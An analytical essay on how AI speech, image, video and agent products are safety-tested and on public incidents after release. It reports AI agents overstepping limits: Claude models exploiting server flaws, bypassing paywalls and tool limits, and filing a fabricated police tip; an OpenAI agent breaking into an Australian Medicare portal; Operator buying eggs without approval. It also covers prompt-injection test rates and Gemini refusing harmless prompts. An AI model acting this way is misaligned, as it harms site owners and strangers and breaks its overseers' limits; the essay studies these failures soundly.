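### GPT-Live, two years later

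Red teaming of OpenAI's GPT-Live models, released in July 2026, began on a version with no safety training and none of the finished product's filters. OpenAI then held two more rounds as it added safeguards. Testing without filters makes it easier to tell whether the model itself behaves well, because a good filter can hide the model's bad behavior in the finished product.

The testers looked at impersonation, childlike voices, scams, self-harm and distorted audio, among other topics. Their early findings led OpenAI to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. Voice cloning and impersonation needed less attention because the model complied with OpenAI's policy by default.

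GPT-4o's best-known fault, copying a voice unprompted, thus did not show up as a problem in a later model that had received no safety training. Perhaps Kyutai was right that speaking in one consistent voice during post-training is enough to prevent it, but this is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't said whether the early version had already learned its preset voices. The tests are also better evidence about misuse than about unprompted mimicry, since tests of cloning and impersonation would normally involve a request for someone's voice. OpenAI published no count of replies in which the model copied a voice unprompted. It also didn't publish precision and recall for a voice classifier, as it had for GPT-4o.

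OpenAI said at launch that GPT-Live had safeguards against imitating a real person's voice. In September 2026, it gave developers a wider choice of voices and offered custom voices on request. A check against approved voices now has to distinguish between more voices, some of which may be based on real people.

The numerical results come from two voice-native evaluations. For the first, OpenAI took recordings from users who had agreed to share them, removed personal information and transcribed the audio. It then generated replies and scored them for safety. OpenAI does not make clear whether the models received the recordings or only the transcripts. If they received only transcripts, this test would miss the effects of intonation and noise, much as the tests of GPT-4o did. For the second, OpenAI wrote prompts based on its safety policies, aimed them at rare and borderline cases, and converted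 them to synthetic speech.

The table compares GPT-Live-1 with its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode. Higher scores are safer.

| Category | Real prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
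| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 | 0.97 |

GPT-Live-1 mini, the smaller model for free users, improved even more on real prompts about illicit behavior, from 0.60 to 0.94. On self-harm, it scored 0.92, while the model for paying users scored 0.96.

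#### The fall on emotional reliance

Emotional reliance means a user comes to depend on the model for emotional support or company. OpenAI had been concerned about it since early tests of GPT-4o, when some users told the model things like "This is our last day together." On real prompts, the score fell from 0.88 with Advanced Voice Mode to 0.82 with GPT-Live-1.

OpenAI notes that the fall is not statistically significant, so a difference of this size could plausibly arise by chance, though the two models may still differ in safety. If each model had answered a separate set of prompts, a fall from 0.88 to 0.82 would need about 270 prompts per model to be significant at the usual 5% level. The real test was probably smaller. With 200 prompts per model, for example, the data would be compatible with anything from a fall of 13 points to a rise of one point.

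GPT-Live-1 scored lower on emotional reliance even though OpenAI's choice of prompts favored new models, which makes the fall harder to dismiss. OpenAI built each category around cases that the Advanced Voice Mode models had not handled ideally. If two models each failed in 10 of 100 conversations, but never in the same ones, a test made from the first model's ten failures would give the first model zero and the second full marks, although they are equally safe. This effect may explain some of GPT-Live-1's gains on real prompts.

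The emotional reliance score rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on synthetic prompts. OpenAI says that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that some users keep steering the model toward an unsafe reply. Emotional reliance probably develops over many such exchanges, so the real prompts seem the better guide to it. OpenAI said it would monitor emotional reliance after release.

#### Why the scores are not everyday rates

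A score of 0.82 does not mean that 18% of everyday conversations about feelings go wrong. OpenAI warns that neither set of prompts reflects the rates in real use, because it chose both to be difficult. An everyday failure rate would weight each kind of conversation by how often it occurs:

everyday failure rate = Σ (share of conversations of kind k) × (failure rate for kind k)

The tests give failure rates for a few difficult kinds of conversation, without their shares.

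OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how large the gap between difficult tests and ordinary use can be for a text model. GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on difficult prompts about harassment, so about 18% of its replies broke the rules. OpenAI also had the model write new replies to a broad sample of ordinary conversations, and estimated that about 0.056% of them would potentially violate the harassment policy. OpenAI says the method behind this estimate is experimental and can be significantly biased, but the first rate is about 300 times the second, so only an enormous error would close the gap. In its notes on GPT-5.1, OpenAI described such difficult tests as closer to a "worst case". OpenAI says its monitoring also lets it measure how common problems are with GPT-Live, but the GPT-Live system card gives no such rates.

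The scores are also hard to attribute to a particular network. OpenAI tested GPT-Live together with the text model that does its harder work, as in ChatGPT. This is the right way to test a product, but the gain on illicit behavior may come partly from the text model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. The scores also might not hold with the other text models that developers can now connect. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* observes that OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its predecessor, so the results don't show how it ranks against other companies' voice models.

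All eight categories concern what the model says, not how the voice sounds or when it speaks, although silence and interruption are new outputs of a full-duplex model. OpenAI does test timing, but as a matter of product quality. It reported that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than an earlier OpenAI voice model on a benchmark of pauses, turn-taking and interruptions. Such a benchmark can show that a model interrupts less often, but it would not show whether the model stays silent when a distressed user needs an answer.

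### From dangerous abilities to accidental damage

When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's actions in 2024, it mainly checked whether the model could do something dangerous. The tasks involved steps a model might need to copy itself to other computers or acquire resources, and GPT-4o completed none of them in 100 trials. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, gave GPT-4o 86 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4, the previous model.

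These results were reassuring about deliberate harm, but a weak agent can still do damage by accident. OpenAI said GPT-4o spent much of its time correcting simple mistakes, such as misusing software commands, and such mistakes can be harmful outside a test environment.

By April 2026, OpenAI was measuring accidental damage directly. The table shows its results for GPT-5.5 and three earlier models, and higher is better.

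| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Undoes its own changes perfectly | Preserves the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The first column of scores covers accidental destruction in general. The other two cover a situation OpenAI considers especially risky, in which an agent has to undo or clean up its work while a user or another agent is changing the same files. Suppose an agent edits ten files over an afternoon while the user corrects a paragraph in one of them, and the user then asks the agent to undo its changes. The easiest way is to restore the whole folder to its state before the agent started, but that also deletes the user's correction. To keep the correction, the agent has to distinguish its own changes from the user's. OpenAI trained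 its agents for this by adding simulated user edits to long tasks.

GPT-5.5 scored best of the four models on every measure, but it still failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of these difficult cases. OpenAI says the model is significantly better at undoing its own work while respecting the user's changes. Perfect reversions nearly tripled from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5, but the share of cases in which the user's work survived rose only from 53% to 57%.

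If a perfect reversion requires the user's work to be intact, the last two columns can be combined. When GPT-5.4 Thinking preserved the user's work, it also fully reverted its own changes in about a third of cases (0.18 / 0.53). For GPT-5.5, the figure is about nine in ten (0.52 / 0.57). OpenAI seems to have been much more successful at teaching the model to clean up its own changes than to protect users' work. Protecting that work surely matters more to users, because leftover changes are a nuisance, while lost work may be gone for good.

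GPT-5.3-Codex avoided destructive actions more often than GPT-5.2-Codex, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.76, but it preserved the user's work in only 8% of the reversion cases, down from 18%. A developer that looked only at the first test would have concluded that the newer agent was safer.

### Asking before acting

An agent can also avoid damage by asking the user before it takes a risky step. OpenAI trains its models to follow a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about which actions need approval. OpenAI puts the policy in the system message, so it can change the rules without retraining the model. Developers who use the model in their own products can set different rules.

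In tests of computer use, GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 on financial transactions, 0.98 on high-stakes communication and 0.94 on other confirmations. The three earlier models scored nearly the same, with 0.99 to 1.00 in the first two categories and 0.91 to 0.94 in the third.

These scores are much higher than those for undoing changes, perhaps because the task is easier. An agent can easily recognize a payment page, but it may not realize that restoring an old version of a folder is risky, and so have no reason to ask. Good results on confirmations therefore give little assurance against accidental deletion. OpenAI also did not report how often the models asked unnecessarily. An agent that requested approval for every click would never miss a required confirmation, but its users would probably soon approve everything without reading.

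Prompt injection is a different danger, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI tested it by placing known attacks in the results that tools return to the model. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.649, GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.971, GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.998 and GPT-5.5 0.963. The failure rate thus rose from 0.2% to 3.7% between the last two models. That is still far below the 35% of GPT-5.1 Thinking, but an attacker can try many times. Prompt injection is misuse by an outsider rather than spontaneous behavior, though the user may see only an agent that suddenly does something strange.

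People can now ask voice assistants to do things for them, which combines speech and action in one product. OpenAI tested GPT-Live-1 with spoken requests that contained pauses, hesitations and self-corrections, and scored the resulting sequence of tool calls. Another benchmark reports the share of 97 banking tasks that the system completes successfully. In a completion rate, an assistant that gives up on a transfer gets the same zero as one that sends the money to the wrong account, although only the second has done any harm. A developer would have to examine the effects of failed attempts to learn how risky such an assistant is.

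The figures for both product lines are somewhat dated. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of its system cards, lists a later card for GPT-Live-1.1 and several for the GPT-6 models.

### Tests that start from known faults

Most of these measurements covered behavior that someone had already noticed. OpenAI turned the red teamers' findings on GPT-4o into several numerical tests. It based the voice-native evaluations partly on how it had seen people use Advanced Voice Mode, and it built GPT-5.5's difficult prompts around the failures of earlier models. Such tests are good at showing whether a known fault is becoming rarer, but developers will usually have no test for a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

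The estimate from ordinary conversations partly avoids this problem, because OpenAI does not choose the conversations for their difficulty. For GPT-5.5, it took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed the last reply, had the new model write another, and labeled the results automatically. OpenAI did something similar with recent work by coding agents inside the company, though someone still has to decide which properties to label.

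The method suits text better than live speech. In a written conversation, the new model can take over at the last reply without changing anything that came before. A full-duplex conversation has no such point, because the user may stop, laugh or start again in response to any sound the model makes. A recording of a user talking to the old model contains the user's reactions to that model's timing and voice. If the new model interrupts at a different moment, the rest of the recording no longer fits, and the developer needs a person or a simulated user to continue the conversation.

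## Incidents in released speech, image and video products

Far more people use a model after release than in any test, and some of them film what goes wrong. The public evidence for such a fault is often one short video and, at best, a few sentences from the developer. The strength of that evidence varies a good deal from case to case.

### Sounds like advertisements in ChatGPT's voice

In June 2025, OpenAI upgraded Advanced Voice Mode for paying users, giving it more natural pauses, emphasis and emotion. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* warned that "rare hallucinations", in which the model produced sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music, "persist with this update". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's voice is now more natural and can consistently translate conversations* mentions a user who reported that ChatGPT played an advertisement in the middle of a conversation, although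 OpenAI served no advertisements at the time.

OpenAI said it was investigating and working toward a solution. Less than six weeks later it gave the same upgrade to free users, and its notice did not mention the sounds. The release notes list no fix for them during the rest of that summer, or between mid-November 2025 and late February 2026. They do list a fix for another voice fault, in which the model sometimes repeated users' custom instructions to them. GPT-Live has since replaced the older voice model, which may have ended the stray sounds. Any that remain would be a little harder to notice, because OpenAI designed GPT-Live to make small noises such as "mhmm" while the user is talking.

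There is little reason to doubt that the sounds occurred, since a company gains nothing by inventing a defect in its own product. But OpenAI called them "rare" without giving a number, and its notice included no recording. A recording would help identify the cause. If the advertisement matched a real one word for word, the model had probably memorized it, as an early version of Moshi memorized a 16-second segment. An advertisement for a nonexistent product would suggest that the model had learned only what advertisements sound like.

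In February 2026, OpenAI began testing real advertisements in ChatGPT for some adults in the United States. It labels the ads and separates them visually from the answer, which helps only users looking at the screen. In 2025, a user who heard a sales pitch could be sure it was a mistake, but that is now less certain.

### Gemini Live answers itself

*Gemini on your Google Home talking to itself?* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a Google Home user's video of Gemini Live, Google's spoken conversation mode, running on a Nest Hub smart display. Gemini invites the user to chat, appears to pick up its own voice as new input, answers it, and continues the exchange with nobody else speaking. The user said that this goes on for about a minute before Gemini crashes, and that the feature had become unusable.

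Other users added reports, including one that Gemini had picked up its own spoken confirmation of a timer and set the same timer again. A duplicate timer is only a nuisance, but an assistant that could place orders or make payments might repeat those in the same way.

In September 2026, Google's support account on Reddit acknowledged that Gemini Live cut itself off on certain devices, and announced that a fix was on its way to users. Google did not name the cause or the devices, or say when the rollout would finish.

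The self-interruption is well established, though not measured, because a video shows it and the developer acknowledged it. The duplicate timer is less certain, because it rests on one user's comment and Google's statement does not mention it. The cause is also uncertain. Earlier in the year, Gemini had a similar problem in cars with Android Auto, where it would start to answer, switch back to listening in mid-sentence and respond to what it had just said. Some people blamed the delay in Bluetooth audio, but Keverenge points out that the reports from home devices cast doubt on that theory. Someone also reported the behavior in the phone app, where a user could easily repeat the conversation with headphones on.

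The length of the loop suggests that, on the device in the video, each reply is likely to trigger another. Suppose that each reply lasts six seconds and triggers the next with probability r. The probability of ten in a row, which would fill a minute, is then r¹⁰, or 0.1% if r is 0.5 and 35% if r is 0.9. If one user repeatedly sees minute-long loops, r must be high on that user's device, though it may be close to zero on most others. The average over all devices would then be low even though the product doesn't work on a few of them. Google was also extending Gemini Live to speakers released years earlier, and test results from a new speaker may not apply to an old one with different microphones.

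### Emma and the letter A

Emma is a video avatar that the Seattle company Nuance Labs released on 9 November 2026. *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (Nuance Labs, 2026) describes the underlying model as full-duplex and audiovisual, so it generates a face and a voice while it listens. The face and voice come from Courtney Goffney, an actress who licensed her likeness to the company.

In a clip that spread widely at the start of December, someone asks the AI avatar Emma to say the letter A a hundred times without pausing. *Le pidió a una inteligencia artificial repetir la letra ‘A’ 100 veces* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Emma first tries to decline and then agrees. After several repetitions, the voice speeds up and distorts until it sounds like screaming and laughter, and the face stretches, with eyes and mouth wide open. IBTimes UK's *AI Avatar 'Emma' Melts Down Into Screams and Laughter*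 (2026) describes the sounds in much the same way. Both articles describe the same clip, so they count as one observation.

A second clip is more useful as confirmation. In *网友要求艾玛无标点连念100遍oatmeal 艾玛复读失控崩溃*, Houson猴姆 (2026) reports that a user asked Emma to say "oatmeal" a hundred times with no punctuation or spaces. The speed and pitch of the speech gradually went out of control, and then the avatar froze.

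Having two clips makes a hoax less likely and also helps explain the cause. A hundred A's without a pause sound much like a scream, so a model that continues familiar sounds might drift from one to the other. That explanation fits "oatmeal" much less well. A general breakdown under repetition fits both clips better, and text models have a similar weakness. In 2023, researchers found that when they told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it eventually stopped repeating it and sometimes printed passages from its training data. Such a breakdown looks like garbage in text, but Emma has a human voice and face, so people saw someone in agony.

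Viewers also made much of a line from before the breakdown. The commentator in *Emma AI Is Creepy as Hell. People Keep Talking to it Anyway* (Courquet-Lesaulnier, 2026) recalls that Emma asked, "What do I get out of this?", and says that for a second it sounded as if it expected an answer. A more ordinary explanation is that Nuance Labs wanted Emma to show some resistance to silly requests, though presumably not to scream. The company says it deliberately gave Emma a personality with opinions, one that will disagree with the user.

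Skinner (2026) writes in *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral* that *Newsweek* asked the company for comment. Herrera's account of the clip includes no explanation from Nuance Labs and no fix. At launch, the company had called the product intentionally limited, "even annoyingly so", but it described limits such as never claiming to be human. Without a statement from the developer, the evidence is weaker than for ChatGPT or Gemini Live, but anyone could talk to Emma, so skeptics could make the same request themselves.

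### Gemini's pictures of people

Google's best-known image failure involved Imagen 2, a separate image model used by the Gemini app, rather than a native multimodal model. Google added pictures of people to the app in early February 2024, and within three weeks users were sharing false historical scenes. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as well as apparent refusals to generate pictures of white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that Google suspended the generation of all pictures of people on a Thursday and explained what had happened the next day.

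In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) named two causes of the errors. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because a user anywhere in the world who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Second, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

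Google had anticipated that the model would have to choose a skin color for everyone it drew, and its policy for that choice caused the false scenes. A test that asked for pictures of teachers, nurses and football players and measured how varied they were would have given the feature a high score, and more thorough tuning would have raised it. Someone could catch the problem only by asking for a picture in which variety would be an error.

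Nobody had asked Gemini to change the ethnicity of historical figures, so the behavior was spontaneous when judged by the feature that went wrong. Some users presumably looked for more examples after the first ones spread, but that was not misuse, because asking for a picture of a Viking is an ordinary request.

Michigan Public (2024) quotes a note to staff in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the offense and bias "completely unacceptable" and promised improved launch processes, evaluations and red teaming. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned but did not guarantee that it would never produce embarrassing pictures again. Google restored the generation of pictures of people about six months later with a newer image model, at first only for paying users.

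The evidence is unusually good because many people produced such pictures independently, and Google confirmed them and published an explanation. But the explanation is Google's own, and the company did not release the tuning instructions or a comparison of results with and without them. That comparison would be needed to tell how much each of the two faults contributed.

### A voice from a photograph

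In February 2026, the Chinese company ByteDance opened its video model Seedance 2.0 to testing. Pan Tianhong, founder of the technology outlet MediaStorm, uploaded a photograph of himself, and the model produced a video of him speaking in a voice nearly identical to his own, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). Pan said he had supplied no text, prompt or voice recording: "I only uploaded my face" (CGTN, 2026).

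Seedance 2.0 generates picture and sound together, so when it animates a face it has to give the person a voice. A face offers a few clues to the voice, such as sex and approximate age, but they would fit millions of people. Sixth Tone reports that the model also recreated Pan's office and a view of him from behind from a single photograph. Those details make it unlikely that the model inferred his voice from the shape of his face.

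It is more plausible that Seedance's training data already included material about Pan. He is a popular video creator, and if his videos were in the data, they would have shown his face together with his voice and his office. The photograph would then have been enough for the model to generate the other two. This is an inference, which could be tested by uploading photographs of people who have never published a video. If listeners can't match the resulting voices to the right people more often than chance, the model recognizes faces from its training data and cannot deduce a voice from an unfamiliar face.

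Who is at risk depends on how the model produces the voice. If it inferred voices from faces, anyone with a photograph online would be at risk. If it reproduces voices from its training data, the danger is mostly to people with many public recordings, such as creators, teachers and politicians. Either way, a developer cannot prevent voice imitation just by refusing voice recordings as input.

ByteDance suspended the feature. CGTN adds that the company stopped accepting images and videos of real people as references and would allow videos featuring real people only after identity verification. These measures restrict what users can upload but don't change what the model has learned about Pan's voice.

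The evidence comes from a single test by Pan and depends largely on his own judgment that the voice sounded like his, though his audience knows his voice and could judge for itself. The suspension lends some support, but a cautious company might have done the same after any widely shared complaint. The evidence would be stronger if strangers had picked out Pan's voice from a set of similar ones without seeing the picture.

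### The hidden mole

Some uncanny matches do not need an explanation of this kind. In September 2025, many people in India used Gemini to turn photographs of themselves into portraits in a vintage sari. One woman posted that her portrait showed a real mole on her left arm, although long sleeves had covered it in the photograph she uploaded. Her post went viral, and many viewers concluded that Gemini had information about her body that she had never given it.

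Coincidence could easily produce such a match. Suppose that a million people make a portrait with bare arms, that the model adds a mole to the arm in one portrait out of 100, and that one person in 20 has a mole in roughly that place. (These numbers are invented.) If the model knows nothing about the people's arms, the expected number of matches is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 500

Each of those 500 people would be startled, and one of them is enough to start a viral story. Another 9,500 people would get a portrait with a mole they don't have, but they would see it as a small error, if they noticed it at all, and have no reason to post about it. Of the 50,000 people who do have a mole there, 49,500 would get a portrait without it, and they would have no reason to post either.

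Gemini might also have had the information from elsewhere, such as another photograph the woman had shared with it. If the mole was instead a coincidence, the model should draw moles equally often on people with and without a hidden mole. Twenty volunteers in long sleeves, half of them with a mole on the arm, could test this in an afternoon if each made several dozen portraits from a fresh account.

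Pan's case is harder to attribute to chance, because several things matched at once and a voice is much more distinctive than a mole. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance of producing a voice that close and, independently, a one in 1,000 chance of inventing an office that similar, it would produce both once in a million attempts on average.

### Grok with and without a request

In August 2025, Jess Weatherbed, a reporter for The Verge, tried the new video tool in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Weatherbed asked for pictures of the singer Taylor Swift celebrating with friends at the Coachella music festival, picked one and selected the video setting "spicy". The clip showed Swift tearing off most of her clothes, though the prompt had not mentioned nudity.

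Whether users requested the nudity depends on how one interprets "spicy". A user who selects that setting surely expects something suggestive, but it didn't always produce nudity, and a user could not know in advance how it would depict a real person. When Weatherbed asked the image generator directly for nude pictures, it returned blank squares. The tool therefore blocked explicit requests for nudity but sometimes produced it when the request didn't mention it, as one would expect if the safeguard mainly checked the user's words.

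xAI's own policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, and the company has given no account of the cause comparable to Google's. The evidence comes from a single reporter, but Weatherbed described the steps exactly and saw the result in several clips. It is good evidence of what the setting could do, and somewhat weaker evidence of spontaneous behavior, since the setting itself was an invitation.

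The wave of sexualized images that began around the end of 2025 was plainly misuse. On the social network X, users replied to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, and told Grok to put the people in them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok complied and posted the results publicly. After governments in several countries protested, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. In mid-January 2026, X said it had blocked the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

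This was foreseeable. In 2019, an app called DeepNude had offered to undress women in photographs. xAI's policy covered at least the worst of the images, and Weatherbed's article had appeared less than five months earlier. Unlike ChatGPT's stray sounds, this behavior did not have to be discovered, and xAI could have tested for it by typing the request that thousands of users later typed. The EU has since banned AI "nudification" apps.

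The Grok case is also the only one here with an estimate of scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 of the images that Grok had posted on X over 11 days. From these it estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The sample was random, so it can support such an estimate. But it included only images, not the requests people made, so it can't be used to calculate an attack success rate, the share of such requests that Grok fulfilled.

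### From a clip to a rate or a cause

One authentic recording is enough to prove that a product can behave in a certain way. If an ordinary request triggered the behavior, the recording also shows that triggering it took no special skill.

The number of recordings is much weaker evidence of how often conversations go wrong. If people have N conversations with a product, a share p of them goes wrong, and users post a share s of those, the expected number of posts is N × p × s. Courquet-Lesaulnier reports that, according to Nuance Labs, people had more than a million conversations with Emma and a second avatar, Nora, in the first two weeks. Two posted clips from a million conversations would be consistent with breakdown rates that differ by a factor of 100. The expected number of clips is two if one conversation in 1,000 breaks down and users post one breakdown in 500, and it is also two if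 one conversation in 100,000 breaks down and users post one breakdown in five.

A failure rate over all conversations may also be the wrong measure when a specific request triggers the failure. Few people ask an avatar to say "oatmeal" a hundred times, so Emma's overall failure rate could be tiny even if that request caused a breakdown every time. The overall rate is the right measure for the stray advertisements, since no particular request seems to trigger them.

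Users are much more likely to post some faults than others. People share recordings of a voice model screaming or a generated image of a Black Nazi soldier, but few would post a voice that had become slightly colder or a portrait that made them look a few years younger, even if it happened every day. Public incidents therefore overrepresent faults that are dramatic, funny or easy to show in a few seconds, which may not be the harmful ones.

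Causes are even harder for outsiders to establish, because users can't observe a product's components separately. The loop on the Nest Hub could start in the microphone, the echo cancellation, the software that decides whose turn it is, or the model, and the video would look the same in each case. Google could narrow down the cause by feeding the same recording to the model with and without the echo. Of these incidents, Gemini's pictures of people are the only one for which a developer published a cause.

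Users may stop posting clips of a fault after a fix either because the fix worked or because they have seen the fault before and no longer bother to film it.

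## Incidents with agents acting on real systems

Users discovered most of the faults in speech and image products by hearing or seeing them. An agent's mistake may happen on a stranger's website, whose owner has no reason to look for it. In two cases from mid-2026, a police department and a national government learned what an agent had done on their websites only when the agent's developer told them, almost three months later.

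### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites and servers. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on websites, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past a limit in their web-fetching tool.

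The groups differ greatly in seriousness. Shortening a link harms nobody, but a person who ran commands on a stranger's server without permission would be committing a crime in many countries. Anthropic says all the cases had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't check most of what happened. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Claude agents used a State Department form to file 20 incomplete visa applications, which nobody processed.

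Anthropic's name for the most common pattern is "persistence". As Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company, a model that can't complete its task "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Training could easily encourage this. Suppose that an agent scores 1 for completing a task and 0 for stopping, and that a workaround succeeds with probability q and brings a penalty c with probability d. The expected score of the workaround is then

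q − d × c

and the workaround beats stopping whenever q is greater than d × c. If nobody checks how the agent completed the task, d is zero, and even a long shot is better than giving up. This is only an argument about incentives, and there is some evidence against a simple version of it. When Anthropic examined its training for a related fault, a tendency to misread evidence in favor of carrying on, it found examples, but they did not become more common as training went on. The company says it is changing its training to make persistence rarer.

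Such actions are hard to find even for a developer that keeps complete records. After some Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model read, wrote and did. It found three incidents and disclosed them in July. In August, while gathering records for METR, the company noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that had web addresses or other signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found no other incident as serious as those four. The cases in the October report are milder, so they don't contradict that result, but a search for break-ins could easily miss a polite message in a web form.

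Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behavior reliably. The suspension protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic. In September, Anthropic reported that its newer models took harmful actions in a simulated test only after stating that they were in a simulation, and it was unsure how far the results applied to the real world. The suspension is also limited to evaluations, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted forms and worked around restrictions during internal use as well.

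### One witness statement in three settings

The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model that Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes as particularly effective at coding and computer use. During an automated test on 18 July 2026, the model had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch but left no contact details.

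The page contained no description to match. The model seems to have written what people typically write in such a form, whether or not it was true.

Anthropic's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and any destructive submission, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. The false tip is therefore a poor example of persistence, because the model did not have to get around a restriction to submit it. The model did roughly what it was told to do in the test, but nobody should have told it to do that on that page.

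The same sentences are harmless when a user in a chat asks for an example of a tip to the police, and they might be useful to someone who designs such forms. They complete the exercise when entered in a copy of the form on a test server, and an automated grader would probably give them full marks. They are a false witness statement when submitted through the live form. A filter that checks only the text must either let the false statement through or block the innocent request.

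The tip fits none of OpenAI's 2022 moderation categories, and it refers to the killing only as "this case". OpenAI's 2023 usage policy fits slightly better because it banned fraud, but fraud usually means deceiving someone for gain, and nobody stood to gain from the tip. The policy's clause on simulated people also fits poorly because the nonexistent witness could not consent, although a label would have helped.

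The ordinary rule of honesty fits better. Developers were already training chatbots not to state falsehoods, and a program cannot have seen someone on a street. But an invented example is a lie only when it reaches a reader who has no way of knowing that the model invented it. A model can therefore follow the rule only if it can identify who will read its output, and it has to get that information from the form rather than the sentence. Pennsylvania also makes it an offense to pretend to give police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. The tip fits that description well, except that the law concerns what a person knows, and no person knew about the tip.

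The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, which supports Anthropic's account. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families. The harm was small, but Anthropic was lucky that the tip was marked as spam, because its own safeguards had not stopped it.

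### The Medicare statistics portal

A month before the false tip, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) notes that the agent reached both public and non-public files.

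Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that on 18 June the agent found a way to make the portal's server follow its instructions without an account or password. The agent reached four government systems in all. OpenAI noticed in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier training and evaluation activity after a separate security incident. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox.

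OpenAI took about 58 days to notice anything and about 26 more to send the email, a total delay of 84 days. It explained that it had wanted to complete its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account, but acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Even if it had written on the day of the discovery, Australia would still have waited about eight weeks.

The Australian government was not especially quick either. Staff read the email on 11 September, alerted the country's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays and worries in Canberra. An email to a general inbox is easy to underestimate, and presumably few public servants had a procedure for responding when a company reported that its software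 had broken in without instructions to do so.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the late disclosure. Albanese considered the direct effects minor. The anger was mainly about a company's software entering government systems and the government learning of it months later.

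The breach looks much like what Anthropic calls persistence. An agent needs health statistics that the public interface doesn't fully provide, a situation in which a person would normally write to the agency or do without. In both cases, the developer and the organizations affected confirmed the central facts, so the evidence is stronger than for most of the speech and video incidents, but it doesn't show how often agents do such things.

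### Groceries and a deleted database

Agents had acted without approval before, on a smaller scale. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's browser agent Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees and a tip, without asking him first. OpenAI had promised that Operator would request approval before a purchase, and the company acknowledged that the agent had fallen short of its safeguards. GPT-5.5 later scored 1.00 on asking for confirmation of financial transactions, so this fault seems to have become rare, at least in tests.

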